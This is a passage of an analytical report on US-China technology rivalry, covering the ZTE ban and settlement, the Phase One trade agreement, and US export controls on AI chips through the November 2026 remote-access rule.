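Accounts from inside the talks mostly support Trump's version. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Xi's chief economic adviser, Liu He, had told American negotiators there was no chance of a trade deal unless they lifted the ban. One person familiar with the talks described a "mini-deal" in which China would ease its tariffs on American farm goods in return. The best evidence against this version is a source's remark to the Wall Street Journal that the White House had been "meticulous" in insisting that ZTE was a law enforcement matter.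 But Fortune (2018), which relayed that remark, also reported that the proposal to rescue ZTE came alongside a Chinese offer on farm tariffs, which gave officials a good reason to be careful about how they described the two.

It is harder to say what the United States got. The settlement is between the bureau and ZTE, and the Chinese government promises nothing in it, so if this was issue linkage, only the American concession was in writing. China had reportedly offered to buy another $70 billion of American goods, but William Reinsch, a trade expert at a Washington research institute, called that "peanuts" compared with the $200 billion cut in the trade deficit that Trump wanted. *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (Gillison, 2018) reports that Reinsch found it hard to believe the settlement and the trade talks were not linked, but he also noted that Ross had just come home from Beijing with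 nothing. Trump meanwhile kept preparing tariffs on up to $50 billion of Chinese imports.

The case most likely began as law enforcement and ended as a bargaining chip. Investigators had started work six years earlier, and ZTE had admitted both the original crimes and the later lies. But Chris Johnson, a former CIA analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that Ross could have chosen anything between a slap on the wrist and destroying the company, and had chosen to destroy it. Because the penalty was so severe, Trump could offer a large concession by easing it.

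Ross argued that ZTE had not been punished lightly, since it had paid another $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will allow China's ZTE to get back in business* quotes him as saying, "We still retain the power to shut them down again." Navarro promised that ZTE would be "shut down" after one more offence, according to a Reuters report carried by Radio Farda. But the United States had made nearly the same threat in 2017, carried it out, and then reversed the ban within three months at the request of China's president. A former Obama administration official called this "a horrible precedent", because other governments would learn to impose a tariff or restriction and then offer to lift it in exchange for leniency in a criminal case.

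The $400 million in escrow may therefore be a more believable threat than a new denial order, although it is much smaller. The money is already in an American bank, which must hand over whatever part the bureau demands as soon as the bureau orders it to. Nobody would lose a job, and American suppliers would keep ZTE as a customer. A new denial order would put the president back where he was in May 2018, with a large Chinese company about to close and Xi calling him about it.

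### What Congress did

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to restore the ban. Their main complaint was that the deal left a security risk in place, because intelligence agencies had warned about ZTE's equipment and the settlement dealt only with its exports. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, called it a very bad deal. Not every Republican objected. Senator John Cornyn said that replacing the board and adding compliance officers went "a long way" towards meeting some of his concerns.

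In June the Senate adopted a measure to block the settlement (Detrick, 2018, *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE*). Its sponsors attached it to the annual defence bill, which also contained measures the administration wanted, so that Trump would find it hard to veto. Ross and other officials lobbied against the ZTE measure, according to Fortune (2018). The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. But the House had passed its own version, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped the ZTE provision when they merged the bills in July.

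The act that Trump signed on 13 August instead bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from ZTE, Huawei and several other Chinese companies. This was far milder for ZTE than the Senate's plan, because ZTE lost the US government as a possible customer but kept its American suppliers. The episode was a warning to the Chinese government that Congress might try to cancel any concession a president made, and that Congress had come fairly close to doing so in this case.

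### Chips and "core technologies"

Chinese AI developers were at least as exposed to such a ban as ZTE, which made phones and network equipment. In Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry*, Huang Bowen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China was catching up in central processors but had not begun to close the gap in graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. An industry association official estimated that China imported up to 95% of the high-end processors, programmable chips and chip-design software it used. The country's leading chipmaker had only just mastered a manufacturing process several generations behind those of its foreign rivals.

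A single order, signed by an acting assistant secretary of commerce, was enough to stop ZTE, which had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List without a guilty plea and was considering adding several of China's largest AI companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Broad controls on AI chips followed in 2022.

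Xi responded to the ban almost at once, telling an audience at a technology company that the Chinese people must "cast aside the illusion and rely on ourselves". At a national cybersecurity conference in April, he called for home-grown innovation in "core technologies". That autumn he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must have critical AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018) also quotes Tan Tieniu, a leading scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told China's legislators that the ban "fully demonstrates" the need for technology that China controls itself.

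The ban may also have sped up spending, but this is less certain. By the summer of 2018 a state-led chip fund was raising 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion), and even companies such as the appliance maker Gree were promising to invest billions of yuan in chips. Baidu and Alibaba announced plans that year to develop AI chips.

But the policy was much older than the ban. The Chinese government had supported the chip industry since 2000. Tan's slogan about "core, high-end and foundational" technologies went back to at least 2006. Between 2013 and 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a company controlled by a state university, spent about $5 billion on two Chinese chip designers and a controlling stake in a networking business. The State Council admitted the weakness in high-end chips in its AI plan, nine months before the ban. A fund does not usually raise 150 billion yuan in three months, so work on raising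 much of that money had probably begun before the ban.

The ban probably affected private companies more than the state. CSET argued that China's technology industry had adopted the party's message of self-reliance only reluctantly, and that American blacklists turned it into a consensus. This is plausible because a company that can buy a better foreign chip has little reason to pay for a worse domestic one until it fears losing its supply. Zhang Suyang, a venture investor, said in April 2018 that chips attracted few private backers because internet companies offered better returns. A few months later, an appliance maker was offering to invest in chips. But such offers were only pledges, made soon after a national humiliation, and the observers Caixin Global spoke to were only predicting a flood of capital. The US blacklisted Huawei just a year later, so any rise in spending after that cannot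 be attributed to the ZTE ban alone.

More money did not quickly bring independence, either. At the end of 2018, DigiChina found that all of China's leading AI chip designers had signed up with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make their chips, so those chips still depended on a manufacturer outside Beijing's control.

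## The 2018 tariff truce and the Phase One agreement

The tariffs that Trump was preparing while he rescued ZTE grew out of an American complaint about how China acquired foreign technology. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had investigated the complaint under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unfair. The dispute led to a tariff war, a truce in December 2018 and the Phase One agreement in January 2020. Phase One stopped the tariffs from rising further, but China bought none of the additional American exports it had promised, and the United States kept tightening its controls on technology.

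### The Section 301 report

USTR published its report on 22 March 2018. It made four main findings, which the Cato Institute's *What Will the US-China Deal Accomplish on Tech Transfer, IP Protection* (2020) compares with the later agreement:

- China used joint venture rules and licensing to pressure American companies into handing over technology.
- It prevented them from negotiating market terms when they licensed technology to Chinese companies.
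- It directed Chinese companies to buy American ones for their technology.
- It supported the hacking of American companies to obtain commercial secrets.

USTR estimated the harm to the US economy at $50 billion a year or more, according to the law firm King & Spalding. China denied forcing anyone to transfer technology.

The last two of the four findings probably mattered most to AI companies, although none of the four is specific to AI. A small American AI company seldom needed a Chinese joint venture partner, but a Chinese investor could buy a stake in it and a hacker could copy its code.

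Trump responded with a 25% tariff on $50 billion of Chinese goods in July and August 2018, then a 10% tariff on another $200 billion in September. China retaliated each time. The 10% rate was due to rise to 25% on 1 January 2019. In November, USTR updated its report and concluded that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China’s Policies and Practices*.

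### The Buenos Aires truce

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce over dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018. According to the White House, Trump would leave the tariff on the $200 billion of goods at 10%, and China would buy a "very substantial" but unspecified amount of American products. The two governments would negotiate on forced technology transfer, intellectual property, cyber theft and other subjects. If they reached no agreement within 90 days, the tariff would rise to 25%.

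Chinese state media's account of the dinner did not mention the 90-day deadline and reported a tentative agreement to remove more tariffs than the American statement covered, according to the law firm Dorsey. In the American version, China had to make concessions within those 90 days or face a penalty, while the Chinese version was closer to both sides backing down. Because there was no joint text, each government could tell its own public that it had given up little.

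Xi also said he was open to letting the American chip company Qualcomm buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. The $44 billion deal had needed approval from Chinese regulators because NXP operates in China. Qualcomm had abandoned it in July and did not revive it, so China gave up nothing by making the offer. Still, the offer suggested that Chinese merger approvals, like the American ban on ZTE, were open to bargaining.

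On the day of the dinner, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. The trade talks went ahead despite the arrest.

The truce held for just over five months. Trump postponed the March deadline, saying the talks were going well, but in early May American negotiators accused China of withdrawing commitments from the draft agreement. On 10 May 2019 Trump raised the tariff to 25%. He and Xi called another truce in Osaka in June, which lasted until Trump announced new tariffs in August.

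### New technology controls during the talks

The annual defence act of August 2018, which barred federal agencies from buying certain ZTE equipment, also contained two much broader laws. One of them, the Export Control Reform Act, gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed new controls. In November, 12 days before the Buenos Aires dinner, the department asked for public comments on 14 categories of technology, including AI and machine learning. In January 2020, nine days before Trump signed Phase One, it began requiring licences, but only for one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

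The other law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, expanded the powers of the committee of US officials that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee had mainly examined purchases that gave a foreign buyer control of an American company, but it could now also examine some minority stakes, such as those that gave an investor access to sensitive technology. The Cato Institute expected this law to do more than Phase One to stop Chinese companies from acquiring technology through investment. Under the law, American officials can block a purchase themselves, whereas under Phase One they would have to show that the Chinese government was behind it.

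On 15 May 2019, five days after the tariff increase, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Huawei to the Entity List. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and designed its own AI chips. The department cited the criminal charges over Iran, which Huawei denied. American companies now needed a licence to sell chips or software to Huawei.

A week later Trump called Huawei very dangerous but said it might be part of a trade deal. After meeting Xi in Osaka, he said American companies could sell to Huawei where there was no security problem. The company stayed on the list, although the department later granted some licences. Chinese officials therefore had good reason to wonder whether the listing was a lasting security measure or something they could negotiate away, like the ZTE ban.

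In October 2019 the department also listed several of China's leading AI companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Four days later, Trump announced the outline of Phase One. The talks continued despite the listings, which suggests that both governments wanted a tariff deal enough to set the technology dispute aside.

### What China promised on technology

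Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the agreement on 15 January 2020, and it took effect on 14 February. The United States halved its tariff on about $120 billion of goods, from 15% to 7.5%, and dropped plans for tariffs on another $180 billion or so. In return, China promised to buy more American exports, protect intellectual property, open its financial sector and stop forcing companies to transfer technology.

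The technology transfer chapter forbids either government to "require or pressure" the other's companies to transfer technology as a condition for a licence, market access or benefits such as subsidies. It covers informal pressure as well as written rules, which matters because an official can warn a company of difficulties in a meeting without putting anything in writing. Governments also may not make companies use local technology in exchange for approvals. The terms of any transfer must be voluntary and market-based, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Forced Technology Transfer Provisions in the CAI and the US-China Phase One* (2021). Most of these duties formally apply to both countries, but they were aimed at China. USTR's fact sheet, *Economic and Trade Agreement Between the United States of America*, stresses that they also bind China's local governments,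 where problems had often arisen.

The chapter answers some of the Section 301 findings much better than others:

| Section 301 finding | What Phase One requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure through joint ventures and licensing | No formal or informal pressure to transfer technology | China does not promise to end joint venture requirements outside finance |
| Unfair terms for licensing technology | Voluntary terms based on the market | Little, because China had already repealed the rules that the United States challenged |
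| State-directed purchases of foreign companies | No support for investments that acquire technology for distorting industrial plans | How to prove that the state directed a private buyer |
| State-backed hacking for commercial secrets | Stronger rules against theft by private hackers | Hacking by the government itself |

The last gap probably exists because the two governments disagreed about what hacking states should be allowed to do. China treats economic espionage as the kind of spying every country does, while the United States distinguishes between stealing from companies and gathering intelligence for national security.

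Experts who spoke to Caixin Global (2020) thought the technology chapter was much the same as what China had accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Zhu Huan, a researcher at the Cato Institute, said the extra detail could still be useful in a dispute. In *US-China Phase One Deal*, Zhou and Gao (2020) pointed out that a 2019 Chinese law already banned officials from forcing technology transfers. They thought the main addition was a duty to run administrative proceedings openly and let American companies defend themselves.

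The United States also had few ways to find out if China broke these promises. In *The U.S.-China "Phase One" Deal*, written for a commission that advises Congress, Bisio, Horne and colleagues (2020) found no monitoring guidelines or clear deadlines in the chapter. The companies involved are the best witnesses to a forced transfer, but they often keep quiet for fear of retaliation by the Chinese government. Without their complaints, American officials would have almost nothing to investigate.

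### Disputes without a judge

If either government thinks the other has broken the Phase One agreement, it first sends a written complaint. Officials of increasing rank then have 45 days to resolve it. If they fail, the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier must meet within 30 days of a request. After that, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or impose a "proportionate" penalty, such as a tariff. It decides for itself whether there was a violation and what penalty is proportionate.

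The accused government may not retaliate if it believes the penalty was imposed in good faith. If it believes the other side acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement. The rules are the same for both countries, but Zhou and Gao expected nearly all complaints to come from the United States, because it had promised so little. China would then have to accept the penalty or withdraw.

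*A New and Controversial Approach to Dispute Resolution Under the U.S.-China Trade* (Chow, 2021) argues that the United States deliberately left a neutral judge out of the Phase One agreement. Earlier US trade agreements sent disputes to independent panels that could rule against the United States. American officials were unhappy with the WTO's appeals body, which had repeatedly ruled against the United States, and they blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. Phase One followed a month later. Chow sees the two events as parts of a plan to replace the WTO with procedures the United States controls.

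The break with earlier practice is good evidence that American negotiators wanted to judge disputes themselves. The larger plan is harder to establish because, as Chow acknowledges, the Obama administration began blocking appointments in 2016, well before the Phase One negotiations. A simpler explanation is that Trump's officials thought tariffs had brought China into negotiations and did not want to lose them to a panel ruling.

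The procedure lets a government punish a violation about 11 weeks after complaining, but a forced transfer might stay hidden for years before anyone complains.

### The $200 billion purchase target

China's promise to buy American exports was much easier to check. It agreed to exceed its 2017 purchases by at least $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021, for a total of $200 billion. The governments kept the detailed product targets secret but published totals for four sectors, which anyone could compare with trade statistics.

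Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked China's purchases throughout the two years. His final count, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), found that China had bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion in covered exports it had committed to buy. That was 57% of the target and $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level.

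| Sector | Extra purchases promised | Share of the full commitment met |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Farm products | $32 billion | 83% |

The pandemic explains part of the failure. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and it fell by 90% in 2020. But the target was unrealistic from the start. American energy companies reportedly warned the administration in January 2020 that they could not produce enough. Sales of Boeing aircraft had collapsed in 2019 after two crashes, and some carmakers had already moved production out of the United States to avoid China's tariffs. Fortune (2020) quoted Bown calling the target "a bit too aspirational".

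Exports of American chips and chipmaking equipment rose. Bown attributes part of the increase to stockpiling by Chinese companies, which feared that new export controls would cut off Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Some of the purchases that counted towards the trade deal were therefore a response to the technology dispute, which the deal had failed to settle.

The targets also fit poorly with the original US complaint that the Chinese state interfered too much in business. Bisio and colleagues reported fears that Beijing would have to order companies to buy American goods. China's remaining tariffs made this more likely, because private buyers had little reason to pay them.

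China was visibly missing its purchase target, but the US did not punish it. Neither Trump nor President Joe Biden imposed new tariffs over the shortfall, and USTR did not open a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, nearly four years after the deadline. In comments to that investigation, ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute in Washington, argued that China had failed to meet its purchase commitments.

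### What the agreement left out

Phase One does not deal with Chinese subsidies or industrial policy, which the administration left for a second phase that never came. The agreement contains no limits on AI and no rules for sharing or restricting AI research. Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) noted that China had not committed to major structural reforms and that US tariffs were largely unchanged. The average American tariff on Chinese goods was still about 19%, up from 3% at the start of 2018. Trump said he was keeping the tariffs because "otherwise we don't have any cards to negotiate with".

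The agreement is also vague about export controls. The United States promised to help make its products available for China to buy, but Zhou and Gao could not tell whether that meant relaxing controls on advanced technology. They also could not tell whether China could excuse a missed purchase target by pointing to an American refusal to sell. The controls then became stricter. In May 2020, four months after the signing, the Commerce Department extended its Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. This cut Huawei off from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which had made its best chips. The department added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

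China was building similar powers. It issued rules for its own blacklist of foreign companies in September 2020 and passed an export control law the next month. Each government could describe its measures as protection against the other's, as in a security dilemma.

### Did Phase One ease the rivalry?

Defenders can point out that the agreement stopped a tariff war that had been getting worse for 18 months. Even Bown, who called the purchase deal a failure, credited the agreement with this and thought its promises on farm trade, intellectual property and finance were worth keeping. Neither government withdrew, and they did not return to a general tariff war until 2025, when they later reached another truce.

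There is also some evidence that China changed its technology transfer practices. In a May 2024 review, USTR concluded that the Section 301 tariffs appeared to have led China to prohibit some forced transfers and drop joint venture requirements in certain sectors. But USTR was judging its own policy, and it credited the tariffs rather than Phase One. China had adopted its law against forced transfers in March 2019, ten months before the signing, so the pressure of the talks may have mattered more than the final text. Biden also used the review to double the tariff on Chinese chips to 50%, arguing that many of the old practices continued.

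Critics have the stronger case on technology. Phase One repeated older promises, gave the United States no good way to check them and left out state hacking. The clearest evidence that it did little to ease the rivalry over AI is that it did not prevent the United States from tightening restrictions on Huawei while China was still supposed to be buying more American goods. A defender might reply, probably correctly, that no trade deal could have settled a dispute about national security, and that keeping the two issues separate made a tariff agreement possible. But this separation also meant that the agreement eased tension mainly over tariffs. Trump had chosen to reduce the trade imbalance through extra Chinese purchases, and China never made them.

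## Chip export controls and the licensed sales to China

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted technology for particular Chinese companies, such as ZTE and Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, to all of China. It has tightened the rules several times since, but the second Trump administration has allowed exceptions in return for a share of the sales revenue. With a licence, a company in China can now buy a chip with almost seven times the processing power of the one Washington blocked in April 2025, though American officials report very few orders.

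### How the October 2022 rules work

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, which it defined as chips with a processing score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The processing score is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The speed of exchange matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS reviewed most applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

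BIS also restricted chipmaking in China, since the country could otherwise have replaced the missing chips with its own. Suppliers need a licence to send anything covered by US rules to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). American citizens and companies need a licence even to service foreign machines in such a factory. BIS can review licence applications case by case if the factory belongs to an American or allied company.

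BIS had used a rule on foreign-made chips against Huawei in 2020. Because Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, BIS extended that kind of rule to all of China. A chip made in Taiwan falls under US rules if its maker used certain American software or technology, or major equipment based on them, and knows that the chip is going to China. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. BIS applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

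BIS justified the rule by citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It argued that China deliberately mixes military and civilian industry, so a supplier often cannot know who will end up using a chip. It also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is not in itself a military threat. BIS skipped the usual consultation because it considered the matter urgent. It set no condition that China could meet to have the rule lifted.

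### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia quickly redesigned its two best chips, the A100 and H100, for China. The new versions, the A800 and H800, had the same processing scores, but Nvidia cut their link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, below one of the two limits. DeepSeek used H800s to develop its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

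BIS took a year to respond. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes two rules that BIS announced on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later. The first, on chips, dropped link speed as a condition, so any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also restricted some weaker chips based on their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise build a powerful system from many small, dense chips. The second rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking machinery.

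Nvidia then designed the H20. Its processing score is just under 2,400, the score at which one of the new density tests begins to apply. But the H20 has very fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, which makes it much better at running a trained model than you would expect from its score. In December 2024 BIS banned sales of high-bandwidth memory by itself to China, but still allowed Nvidia to sell it there inside the H20.

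The scores in this table are Nvidia's published speeds multiplied by the bit length, as in the BIS formula:

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
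| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then licensed from August |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Open to case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Chinese companies had other ways round the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used other design firms as fronts to get Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make its Ascend AI chips. Buyers could also stockpile chips while BIS was preparing its next rule. China's competition regulator had made stockpiling easier in 2020, when it approved a takeover by Nvidia on condition that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of Nvidia's processors.

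Violations can take years to punish. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, although BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015. The company pleaded guilty in July 2025, about ten years after the sales began. That delay would be far too long in the repeated game described earlier.

### The arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan

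The United States could not keep chipmaking machines from China by itself, because many of them come from Japan and from ASML in the Netherlands. If only American companies had stopped selling, they would have lost customers to Dutch and Japanese rivals, and Chinese factories would still have had much of what they needed.

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align their export controls more closely, but they never published the agreement. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It had already kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules, which made the controls look less like a campaign against one country.

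The coordination among allies was partly coerced. The United States can apply its own rules to Dutch and Japanese machines that contain American technology. When BIS extended those rules in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. Each government could therefore either restrict its own companies or let the United States restrict them.

Export controls have reduced American toolmakers' sales to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. Those figures exclude sales through other countries, so the companies' actual losses may have been smaller.

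The allied controls still differ. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees urged the administration to close the gaps, as China appeared to be making breakthroughs in chipmaking, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). Two months later, members of both parties introduced a bill to tighten American controls and align them with Dutch and Japanese ones. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes the bill's aim as locking China out of the world market for advanced chipmaking.

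The arrangement shows that states can coordinate on AI hardware without a treaty or an inspection body, if they broadly agree about the threat and one of them can put pressure on the others. But these states were coordinating against China, which had no part in the talks.

### The H20 deal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, the market it had designed the chip for. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

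The administration reversed itself that summer. In August BIS licensed the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on condition that the companies give the US government 15% of the proceeds. The condition was unusual and possibly illegal. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS to charge for licences.

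The 15% payment in August also weakened the case for the April ban, because it did not make the H20 any safer in Chinese hands. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sale by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H20 does fall far below the H100 in processing power, but it was just as weak when the administration blocked it.

The Chinese government discouraged the sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the competition regulator said Nvidia had broken the terms of the 2020 takeover approval. Officials also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia later reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, which would have brought the US government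 at most $7.5 million.

The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing was using its security complaints to obtain more advanced chips and technical information. Chinese negotiators had also reportedly asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips. That request reveals more about Beijing's aims than the argument over the H20 does, because a government that mainly wanted to buy from Nvidia would have had less reason to make it.

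### The H200 and the missing orders

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). He set the government's share at 25%. The H200 has faster memory than the H100, which BIS had restricted three years earlier, and about the same processing score.

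The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published the terms on 15 January. BIS would now judge each application on its merits for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, fits under the first limit with very little to spare. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
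- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

Some of these terms are easy to check, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed and Nvidia knows how many it has shipped. Finding out who uses the chips after they arrive is harder. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, so it has to rely heavily on Chinese data centres to police their own customers. The volume limit depends on American demand. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship half a million to China.

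The limit has not mattered much so far. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese companies were instead trying to build their own range of chips and related technology, and were "probably many years behind". Bessent gave no sales figures, and he had an interest in presenting the existing sales as small because his department had just written tighter chip rules. But his account fits what happened to the H20.

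A low number of H200 orders doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese engineers dislike the chip. Their government may be discouraging purchases, as it did in 2025, and until November they could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

An export licence controls where a chip goes, but a programmer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Chinese companies rented American chips this way for years, which was much less risky than smuggling them.

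The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it overseas and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On these figures, renting would provide more than four times as much compute as smuggling, though smuggling gets more attention. Both figures are forecasts, and estimates of smuggling are especially uncertain because the people who know most about it have reason to hide it.

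The Biden administration had tried to deal with both problems in its last week in office. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could obtain chips without a licence, most other countries faced limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption that licences would be denied. American companies and many foreign governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

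BIS filed the replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. American officials had been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
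- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion to China. American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training its December 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together score about 32 million, so a similar project in a foreign data centre would now need a licence. BIS counts linked data centres as one to stop operators from splitting a large cluster across buildings.

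A Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each customer's request can go to a different data centre. BIS also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Similar chips can train other kinds of models, so regulators would have to know what the customer is running.

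Enforcement depends mostly on the data centres, which have to investigate who owns their customers. BIS cannot easily inspect a building in Thailand, but it can refuse to let the owner buy more American chips. This is a strong threat to a company that plans to expand, but much weaker if the company already has all the chips it wants. The 90 days end on 17 February 2027, so it is too early to tell how many operators will drop their Chinese customers. China has called the rule a breach of its understandings with Trump but has so far not retaliated.

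### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve an American lead in AI, which gives the United States time to be careful and something to bargain with. Critics answer that the controls push China to make its own chips and convince it that the United States wants to hold it back. Each argument depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

#### Less compute means weaker models

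*Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's testimony to a House committee, calls controls on chips and chipmaking tools critical to American leadership in AI. Statements by Chinese companies support this view. Moonshot AI expects to slow down without overseas data centres, and companies would be unlikely to rent chips abroad if the ones at home were good enough.

Compute matters less for winning users. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours strict controls, estimates that Chinese models' share of worldwide use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), rose from about 1% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Tokens are an imperfect measure because a cheap model can produce many of them doing simple work. But a model seven or eight months behind the best is evidently good enough for many customers.

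#### The controls have reduced China's compute

The export controls have almost certainly held China back, though by less than BIS intended. The best evidence is how few AI chips China could make for itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. FDD Action says that memory, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and processor manufacturing still hold China back. It thinks the United States has the most influence over processors, because making them depends on foreign machines.

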